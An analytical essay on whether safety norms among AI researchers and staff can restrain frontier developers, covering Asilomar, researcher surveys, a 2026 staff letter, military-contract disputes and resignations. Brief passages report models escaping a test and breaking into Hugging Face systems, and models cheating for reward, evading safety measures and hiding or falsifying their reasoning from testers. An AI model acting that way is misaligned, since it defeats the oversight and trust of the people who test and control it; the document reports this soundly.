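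The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to its risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and nobody should attempt the most dangerous ones yet. Nearly everyone approved the closing statement. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, was one of the few who dissented. He had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed restrictions.

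In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned much of the agreement into guidelines. A university that broke them could lose its funding. Biologists who thought the danger was imaginary then had nearly as much reason to comply as those who feared it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the approval he needed at home, and lost some of his federal grants as a result.

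The NIH rules also solved the problem the single careful developer faced in the invented example. A laboratory that followed the rules did not fall behind its American academic rivals, because those rivals depended on the same funder. Several other countries introduced similar rules.

This system did not cover companies without NIH grants, because the NIH had no funding to withdraw from them. Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with recombinant DNA, started in 1976. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none of them. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone within its limits. Elsewhere, companies generally said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, partly because they feared stricter rules. It is unclear how long they would have done so at great expense, because the NIH relaxed the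 guidelines within a few years as experiments went ahead without causing harm.

Some biologists have recently tried to stop a danger much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and its natural predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least another decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders to make clear that they would not pay for it. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

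The scientists' appeal follows the pattern of Asilomar. People who could do the work announced together that they would not, so each could expect the same of the others, and they asked funders to make the expectation binding. They give up little, though, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet and no large company makes money from trying. It is harder to agree on how far to restrict the research that leads up to one, because some mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

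Both cases show that scientists can agree to stop before a disaster, which would be surprising on a strict structure-first account. But the 1974 letter delayed some experiments for only months, and most of the biologists worked for universities, which had no products to sell. Anthropic would have to delay its models while still paying huge computing bills. The biologists gave up little by holding back, so in the invented example's terms, a small *k* was enough.

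### Whether AI has a similar lever

Berg himself doubted that biologists could repeat Asilomar. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that most of the researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many now worked for companies. Many frontier AI researchers also work for companies. These developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a public research agency could hardly influence them by threatening to withdraw its grants.

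AI developers depend on other people who could set conditions. Askell and colleagues suggested rewarding responsible developers with early access to the latest computing power. Developers can't train frontier models without the most advanced chips, which very few companies can design or make. Those companies have even more power over developers than the NIH had over biologists, who could sometimes find another funder.

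But the suppliers' interests are very different from the NIH's, because a chipmaker that refuses an order loses the sale, while the NIH lost nothing when it refused a grant. Some suppliers, including Nvidia, have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit if it grows. If suppliers agreed among themselves to refuse a reckless developer, they might break competition law. A government could order them to refuse, but someone would have to convince it to do so. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so such restrictions work at least to some extent.

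Investors and lenders could also set conditions, because developers have promised to spend far more money than they have. Banks usually require the owner of a building they finance to insure it, and lenders could likewise require a developer to let independent evaluators test its models before release. Most large lenders would have to require this, or a reckless developer would borrow from the others. Investors who own shares across the whole economy have some reason to want such testing, since an AI disaster could damage everything else they own. On Broccardo and colleagues' account, they would do better to vote for testing than to sell their shares. At Anthropic, though, the founders and the trust can outvote them.

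Large customers, such as governments, could also require particular safety practices when they buy AI, much as federal contracting rules required contractors to take affirmative action. This would influence a developer only to the extent that it wanted the contract, and a company with hundreds of millions of paying users might turn the contract down.

Unlike the NIH, chipmakers, lenders and customers would need a reason to give up money or convenience. Staff norms could indirectly supply part of that reason. Officials could not have written the 1976 guidelines alone, so they relied on biologists to say which experiments were dangerous and which precautions would work. A lender or government department that wanted to set conditions for AI developers would need the same kind of advice, and most of the people who could give it work for the developers.

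## Whether safety norms have spread among AI researchers and staff

The advice researchers give lenders and officials will depend on what the researchers consider acceptable. Social scientists have surveyed AI researchers about risk since 2016. Most of their questions are about personal beliefs, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but a safety norm also depends on what researchers expect of each other.

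### What researchers say in surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey that came closer than most to measuring norms. In autumn 2019 they invited about 3,000 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) took part. Among respondents, 68% thought AI safety should be prioritized more than it was, and 59% thought institutions should review potentially harmful research before publishing it. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, though few objected to work on military logistics.

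Many researchers therefore already thought that some work was off limits to their profession. But Zhang and colleagues defined safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which nearly any engineer would want, so the 68% can't all have been worried about a catastrophe.

Grace has led a longer series of surveys for the research group AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The last round took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

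| Round | Respondents (response rate) | Median chance of human extinction or similar | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% (different wording) | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 10% | 72% |

From 2022 on, the main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the average rose only from about 16% to 18%. The median exaggerates the change because most people answer in round numbers, so it jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more, as 51% did in 2024.

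The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similar outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Few respondents can have had a precise estimate in mind.

Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the AI Impacts survey in 2024 replied. Researchers who dismiss the subject may have been less likely to reply, in which case the survey overstates how worried the field is. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is under 4% of those invited. The survey may also miss many of the researchers whose norms matter most to developers' incentives. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less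 and less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

The respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In 2023, about 38% had chosen faster and 35% slower. The share who wanted *much* slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share who wanted slower progress did not grow. By the end of 2024, most researchers who responded agreed that somebody should do more safety research, which requires very little of an individual researcher, but they had no shared view on slowing down, which would cost developers money.

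Extinction was not these researchers' dominant worry, although a researcher can worry more about other things and still believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question.

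These figures predate the events of 2026, and newer ones are much less reliable. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in early October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same poll. Even if the sample of 103 were random, which an online poll's is not, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

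No published survey seems to have asked a random sample of AI developers' staff such questions. The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded video interviews with 22 people and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. All 12 interviewees work or have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were most likely to agree to an interview.

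### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022), a survey of researchers who study how computers process language, asked 480 people for their opinions on a series of disputed statements. Respondents also guessed what share of the field agreed with each statement.

Some of the guesses were badly wrong. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. Researchers who doubted the claim might therefore have overestimated how many of their colleagues disagreed with them.

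Such errors can sustain pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide a view that most of their colleagues share. If 60 of a team's 100 engineers privately think a release is premature, but each guesses that only 20 do, an engineer who would object if 50 colleagues agreed stays silent. Telling the team the real number could change what they do, much as the poll changed what participants did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

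Michael and colleagues' result doesn't show that this happens with AI safety. The statement about scale concerned a scientific question, and 36% of respondents agreed with a separate statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Only about 5% of the target researchers took part, so the sample may have been unusual and the guesses right about the field as a whole.

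Some staff have described a similar silence at AI developers. In an online discussion before the events of 2026, a former OpenAI employee recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, hard to trace to any actual threat. He feared angering people enough to be fired, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed. He thought very few people act on their own view of the risk and nearly everyone watches what others do.

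A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave a more ordinary explanation in the same discussion. He said large companies let staff talk to journalists on the understanding that they won't cause embarrassing headlines, and withdraw permission from anyone who does. He thought staff could speak much more freely in company chat channels. If he is right, outsiders may underestimate how worried staff are, while colleagues who read those channels have a better idea.

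### A letter from the developers' own staff

The researcher at DeepMind also said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would say publicly that everyone should shut down, including their own employer. He was replying to another participant who wanted staff to say this.

On 28 July 2026, more than twenty times that number signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition behind the earlier argument about competitive pressure, but its text was much weaker. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together did not exist. They asked the American government to support an international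 effort to develop those tools.

The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". The letter therefore does not test the prediction about the stronger text.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, saved the list on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, the same total that Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported. Of these, 867 gave a name and 267 signed anonymously. That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter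 Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signatories on the saved list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

These shares are rough. Some employees have no LinkedIn profile, and profiles can belong to people who left months ago or never worked at the company. If a third of the Anthropic profiles were wrong in this way, the company's share would be nearly 15%. Trask's figure of 10,219 for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. He also counted signatories by searching the page for each company's name, which can count someone twice if the name appears twice in their entry.

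The figures also include people who aren't researchers. The list includes a recruiter and several salespeople, and most of the 26,259 profiles probably belong to people who don't train models. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. If so, the letter had more support among the people who are hardest to replace than the overall share suggests.

Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Staff at those two companies were agreeing with their bosses, and they were asking a government to act, which required nothing immediate of their employers. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared the reaction of a manager, a future employer or strangers on the internet.

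The signatories agreed on the request more than on the reasons for it. Dean Ball, who leads strategic planning at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. One of his colleagues opposed stopping and looked forward to sharing the galaxy with superintelligent machines. Another, Leo Gao, thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different fears sign the same sentence. The drawback is that the letter doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or commit developers to do anything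 if they exceed one, and a safety norm would have to do both.

The statement may have changed what staff expect of each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer at OpenAI who privately wanted a way to slow down could now read the names of hundreds of colleagues who wanted one too.

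People can also overestimate agreement. Nanda, who also signed, was glad that "this is consensus across labs", but by Trask's figures about 96% of the staff had not signed. Many of them may have agreed but been on holiday or never seen the letter, and nobody can tell from a list of names how many read it and decided not to sign.

### How a norm might reach more people

An employer can spread a norm by hiring people who already hold it, and newcomers may then pick it up from them. Staff also take their habits with them when they change jobs. AI developers recruit heavily from each other, so an engineer can bring one company's standard for safety tests to another within weeks. But the old company then has one fewer person to defend that standard.

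Senior staff can make it safer for junior colleagues to voice concerns about AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, several researchers publicly backed him within days. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, they included Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead still at the company, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A junior employee who sees a team leader write this learns that people can say so without losing their jobs.

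Private conversations seem to have prepared AI staff for Coxon's warning. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes group chats, encrypted messages and dinners at which staff of rival companies discussed what to do. One Anthropic employee wrote of the warning in a chat, "It's what we've all been saying." At least in that chat, people already knew the others agreed. Some staff had also founded a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for stronger safeguards. Such an organisation can keep a norm going after its founders change jobs.

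A profession can also spread norms through what it expects people to publish. AI researchers have traditionally put their code and models online, free for anyone to use. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but at first released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages until November. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, examines this decision and two later attempts to change how researchers share their work. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

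OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could work only if nobody else built and released the same model. An undergraduate who had tried to reproduce GPT-2 decided to keep his version private after talking to OpenAI and others. But that August, two graduate students released their own copy, months before OpenAI released the full model. Nobody could punish them, and they had done nothing wrong by the usual standards of their field. Shevlane concluded that reformers had achieved "some minor successes", but that progress was slow and that researchers and the field's institutions resisted it.

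One of the later attempts to limit release lasted much longer. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let customers use it through an online service. This allowed OpenAI to watch for misuse, cut people off, and charge for access. Several leading developers now keep their best models private in the same way. Their conduct alone doesn't show that a norm against open release has won, because a company with no safety norm would have the same reason to guard a product it sells.

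The other attempt was at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which in 2020 began requiring authors to describe how their work might affect society. Shevlane points out that authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics in these statements. An author could meet the requirement with a bland paragraph and carry on with the same research, which is decoupling within a single paper.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether written principles affect programmers' decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. Some participants were first shown the code of ethics of the ACM, the largest professional society for computing. Their decisions did not differ significantly from those of participants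 who were not shown the code.

The experiment's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to spread a safety norm by circulating a document. But participants read the code alone and answered hypothetical questions, with no sign that their colleagues followed it or would think less of them for ignoring it. On Bicchieri's account, they had learned about a rule without acquiring a norm. The code may also have told them little they did not already believe. The experiment doesn't show how programmers would respond if everyone on their team had publicly promised to follow the code.

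### Changing minds or changing employers

A safety norm can become more common at a company because staff change their minds (conversion) or because people who already hold the norm join (sorting). Counting worried employees at a single company doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose two developers each have 1,000 staff, of whom 200 want more caution. If 150 of the worried staff at the first company swap places with 150 unworried staff at the second, the second company will have 350 worried staff, or 35%, and the first will have 50. Someone who saw only the second company might conclude that safety norms were spreading fast, even though no one had changed their mind.

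In Centola and colleagues' experiment, groups adopted a committed minority's convention once that minority reached about 25%, so the extra 150 people that sorting brings to the second company might help to establish a norm there that neither company had before. But the first company would lose most of its critics. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a norm at only one company either made no difference or let its rival take the market.

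Some of the difference between developers is probably due to people choosing employers that share their views. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern for safety, and it has attracted people with similar views. By Trask's figures, Anthropic's staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the letter. Coxon, who had worked at both, gave a similar impression in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one person's view. Anthropic's staff may also have been more willing to sign because their chief executive had signed.

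Surveys of the whole field partly avoid this problem, since a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is still in the field. The share who wanted more safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and it is hard to explain that rise by people changing employers. But the field also grew enormously in those years. Many of the 2022 respondents were probably still students in 2016 and may have entered the field with different views, so the share could have risen without older researchers changing their minds.

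The summer of 2026 gives better evidence that individuals changed their minds. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at AI developers. Nine people told The Irish Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed companies were building AI too fast. Companies can't replace much of their staff in a few weeks, so if views did shift, people must have changed their minds or become more willing to say what they already thought.

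That would also mean campaigners deserve only part of the credit. Staff at several companies reacted to the same alarming event, and a few quiet years could make them relax again. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every year, including after they changed jobs.

### Staff who want training to stop

By November some employees wanted much more than the July letter had asked for. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

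Their reasons were partly technical. Developers train models by rewarding success on many tasks, and the sources said more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, even if this means getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes conceal this reasoning or make it misleading. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and sources feared executives would put profit first.

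If this is accurate, some staff now hold a view close to the one the DeepMind researcher had expected fewer than 50 people to express. But the article doesn't show how many. "Many" could mean a tenth of the safety team or half of all researchers. The two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people who list the two companies on LinkedIn, and some may not work at either. Only some of them wanted training to stop. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

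The sources could lose their jobs, so anonymity makes them more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking what they know. A researcher who watched a model deceive its testers is a much better source than a colleague who only heard about it, and several sources may be repeating the same story. The report has some support. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies did not deny that the debates were taking place, and in September six employees had told reporters from The Irish Times that some staff were urging top executives to pause development.

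Anonymous complaints also do less than signatures to build a norm. An engineer who wants training to stop can learn from the article that others agree, but not whether any of them work nearby, how senior they are or whether they would back a public objection. In July, 867 people signed their names to a letter making a much milder request. Nobody has published a comparable list of current employees who want training to stop.

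## Whether staff can make a developer change course

A company's executives can refuse to stop training new models, however many employees want them to. Staff at frontier developers do not seem to have gone on strike or resigned en masse to demand this, so the evidence on their power comes from other disputes. The longest of these is over military work at Google.

### Google's military contracts

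In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The next year roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The signatories were about one in twenty of Google's staff. In June 2018 Google told employees that it would let the contract lapse. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

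Staff had won a real concession, but it cost Google fairly little. Google had told them Maven was worth only $9 million, though managers anticipated much more in emails that later reached the press. The Pentagon also lost little, because Palantir and other companies took over the work. The principles still allowed Google to do many other kinds of military business. In December 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced the $10 billion one. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

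On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The bans had lasted six years and eight months. Because managers had written the bans, they could remove them without asking the employees whose protest had led to them.

### A letter to two rival companies

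A year later the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not agree by 27 February 2026, but Anthropic refused.

The day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). The letter argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

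This is the reasoning of an assurance game. If Google and OpenAI would each hold out as long as the other did, employees could help by giving each company evidence of what the other would do. But a list of employees is poor evidence of what executives will do. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported a statement from OpenAI's chief executive that seemed to be better evidence. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday.

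OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defends the deal as stricter than Anthropic's old contract. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of their safeguards and have employees with security clearances monitor how the Pentagon used them. It had also asked the government to offer other developers the same terms. But the contract permitted "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy required human control.

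The backlash included protests by staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work. OpenAI did not withdraw from the deal, but on 2 March it added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. Altman later called the original deal "sloppy and opportunistic". Staff may deserve some credit for the amendment, though the customers who left were also pressing for changes.

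Google's turn came two months later. On Monday 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. Within hours, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* relates, the press reported that Google had signed. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares the terms with OpenAI's, drawing on legal experts who had seen only parts of either contract:

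| | OpenAI, after its amendment | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Bans intentional surveillance | "Should not be used for" it, which experts think the Pentagon could ignore |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
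| Safeguards in the model | OpenAI keeps control | Google must change them if the government asks |

Google's staff did not get even the partial concession that OpenAI's staff had won. Google managers told their staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military.

### Why the second protest failed

Fewer people protested the second time. About 1,000 had signed the Google letter by early May, and the workforce had grown to about 190,000, so the share who signed was roughly a tenth of that in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees hadn't heard of the letter or the deal because Google never announced internally that it was negotiating. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She also thought layoffs across the industry had made staff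 more cautious.

Google's managers also had more to lose by giving in to staff than they did in 2018. Refusing then lost them one small contract, but by April 2026 they had seen the government order the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's payments were too small to have been the main attraction, since deals of this kind were worth at most $200 million each and Google's parent company takes in more than $400 billion a year. Losing other government business would have been much more serious. Google could also tell its staff that refusing would not keep AI out of classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already signed.

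This fits the structure-first account well, but not perfectly. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that in February Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The company could still turn down a specific weapons project, but a general licence for its main product, Gemini, was harder to refuse and harder for staff to fight, because nobody at Google could see what the military would do with it.

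Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried a different strategy because he doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. He argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that AI companies depend on a few stars, so ten of them, or even one, might be enough. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner thought this was brave, but he also wanted Dean to threaten to resign.

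Turner meanwhile wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight arrangements. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and their juniors reviewed it, but Turner heard nothing more from the senior staff. He learned of the deal from a group chat. In his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain some binding limits. That reasoning assumes the threat would have worked, which is the question here. Dean did leave in August to found a start-up with three colleagues, but he has not publicly indicated that the contract was his reason.

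Several others said openly that they resigned over the contract. Turner left in June, and so did a Google director who said management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). The research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday. These resignations came after Google had signed, when changing course would have meant breaking or renegotiating a government contract. A threat to resign beforehand would have been more useful, but staff could hardly time one for a deal that the company was keeping from them.

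Turner began the campaign hoping that the right person could stop the deal. After losing, he concluded that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. His change of mind is some evidence for this conclusion, but it is one person's interpretation of one campaign.

### The week OpenAI's staff beat its board

Within five days, OpenAI's employees won a much bigger fight than the one over Maven. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the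 four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and nearly all the staff were prepared to leave. The employees had bargaining power as Belfield defines it, because they could inflict an enormous loss by leaving and, given Microsoft's offer, would lose little themselves.

Employees also stood to gain financially if Altman returned. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Press reports put the planned sale at about $1 billion, which would have averaged $1.3 million per employee. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's sparse explanation surely mattered as well, and some people may have signed because everyone around them had. Nobody knows how many would have moved to Microsoft.

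The board never told staff that safety was the reason for the dismissal, so their revolt does not prove that they opposed caution. But some of the people most worried about safety seem not to have joined it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed the letter and names four safety and policy researchers who apparently did not. By the following May, all four had left, along with several colleagues who had similar concerns, and OpenAI had closed the team that studied how to control AI more capable than people.

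A walkout over safety would be much harder to organise. In 2023 the employees could threaten to carry on the same work for another employer. People who think the work itself is reckless can't credibly make that threat, and a successful walkout would probably reduce the value of their shares. They could move to a more careful developer, but they would still be helping to build the technology.

### The price of leaving

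For years, OpenAI employees who wanted to leave and speak freely risked losing a lot of money. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the four researchers, refused to sign. He later estimated that the shares he was risking were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

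Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from warning about risks, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. Staff and journalists won the first change quickly, perhaps because it caused OpenAI some embarrassment but did not cost it money or slow work on its models.

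By 2026, people leaving AI companies could speak much more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said this left him with nothing to gain by talking up the company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He nevertheless criticised OpenAI just as sharply. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners.

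Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and was easy to replace, so his departure can hardly have slowed the company's work. But his post about it drew more than 125 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, the alignment lead who publicly backed him, also said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He may have been writing it already, and the summer's security incidents had given him plenty of other reasons.

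David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the autumn after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy testing the next model that it had almost no time for them. He decided that outside pressure would do more. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to.

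In Broccardo and colleagues' paper, investors had to choose between exit and voice, because someone who sells her shares can no longer vote. An employee with a public reputation can leave and speak out at the same time. For Coxon and Robinson, leaving was mainly a way to be heard, and it worked partly because each was giving something up. Resigning may not keep drawing this much attention. Robinson himself called such resignations "something of a cliché", and later ones are unlikely to reach 125 million people.

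### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who raise concerns without resigning depend on their employer's tolerance. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring its models. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees.

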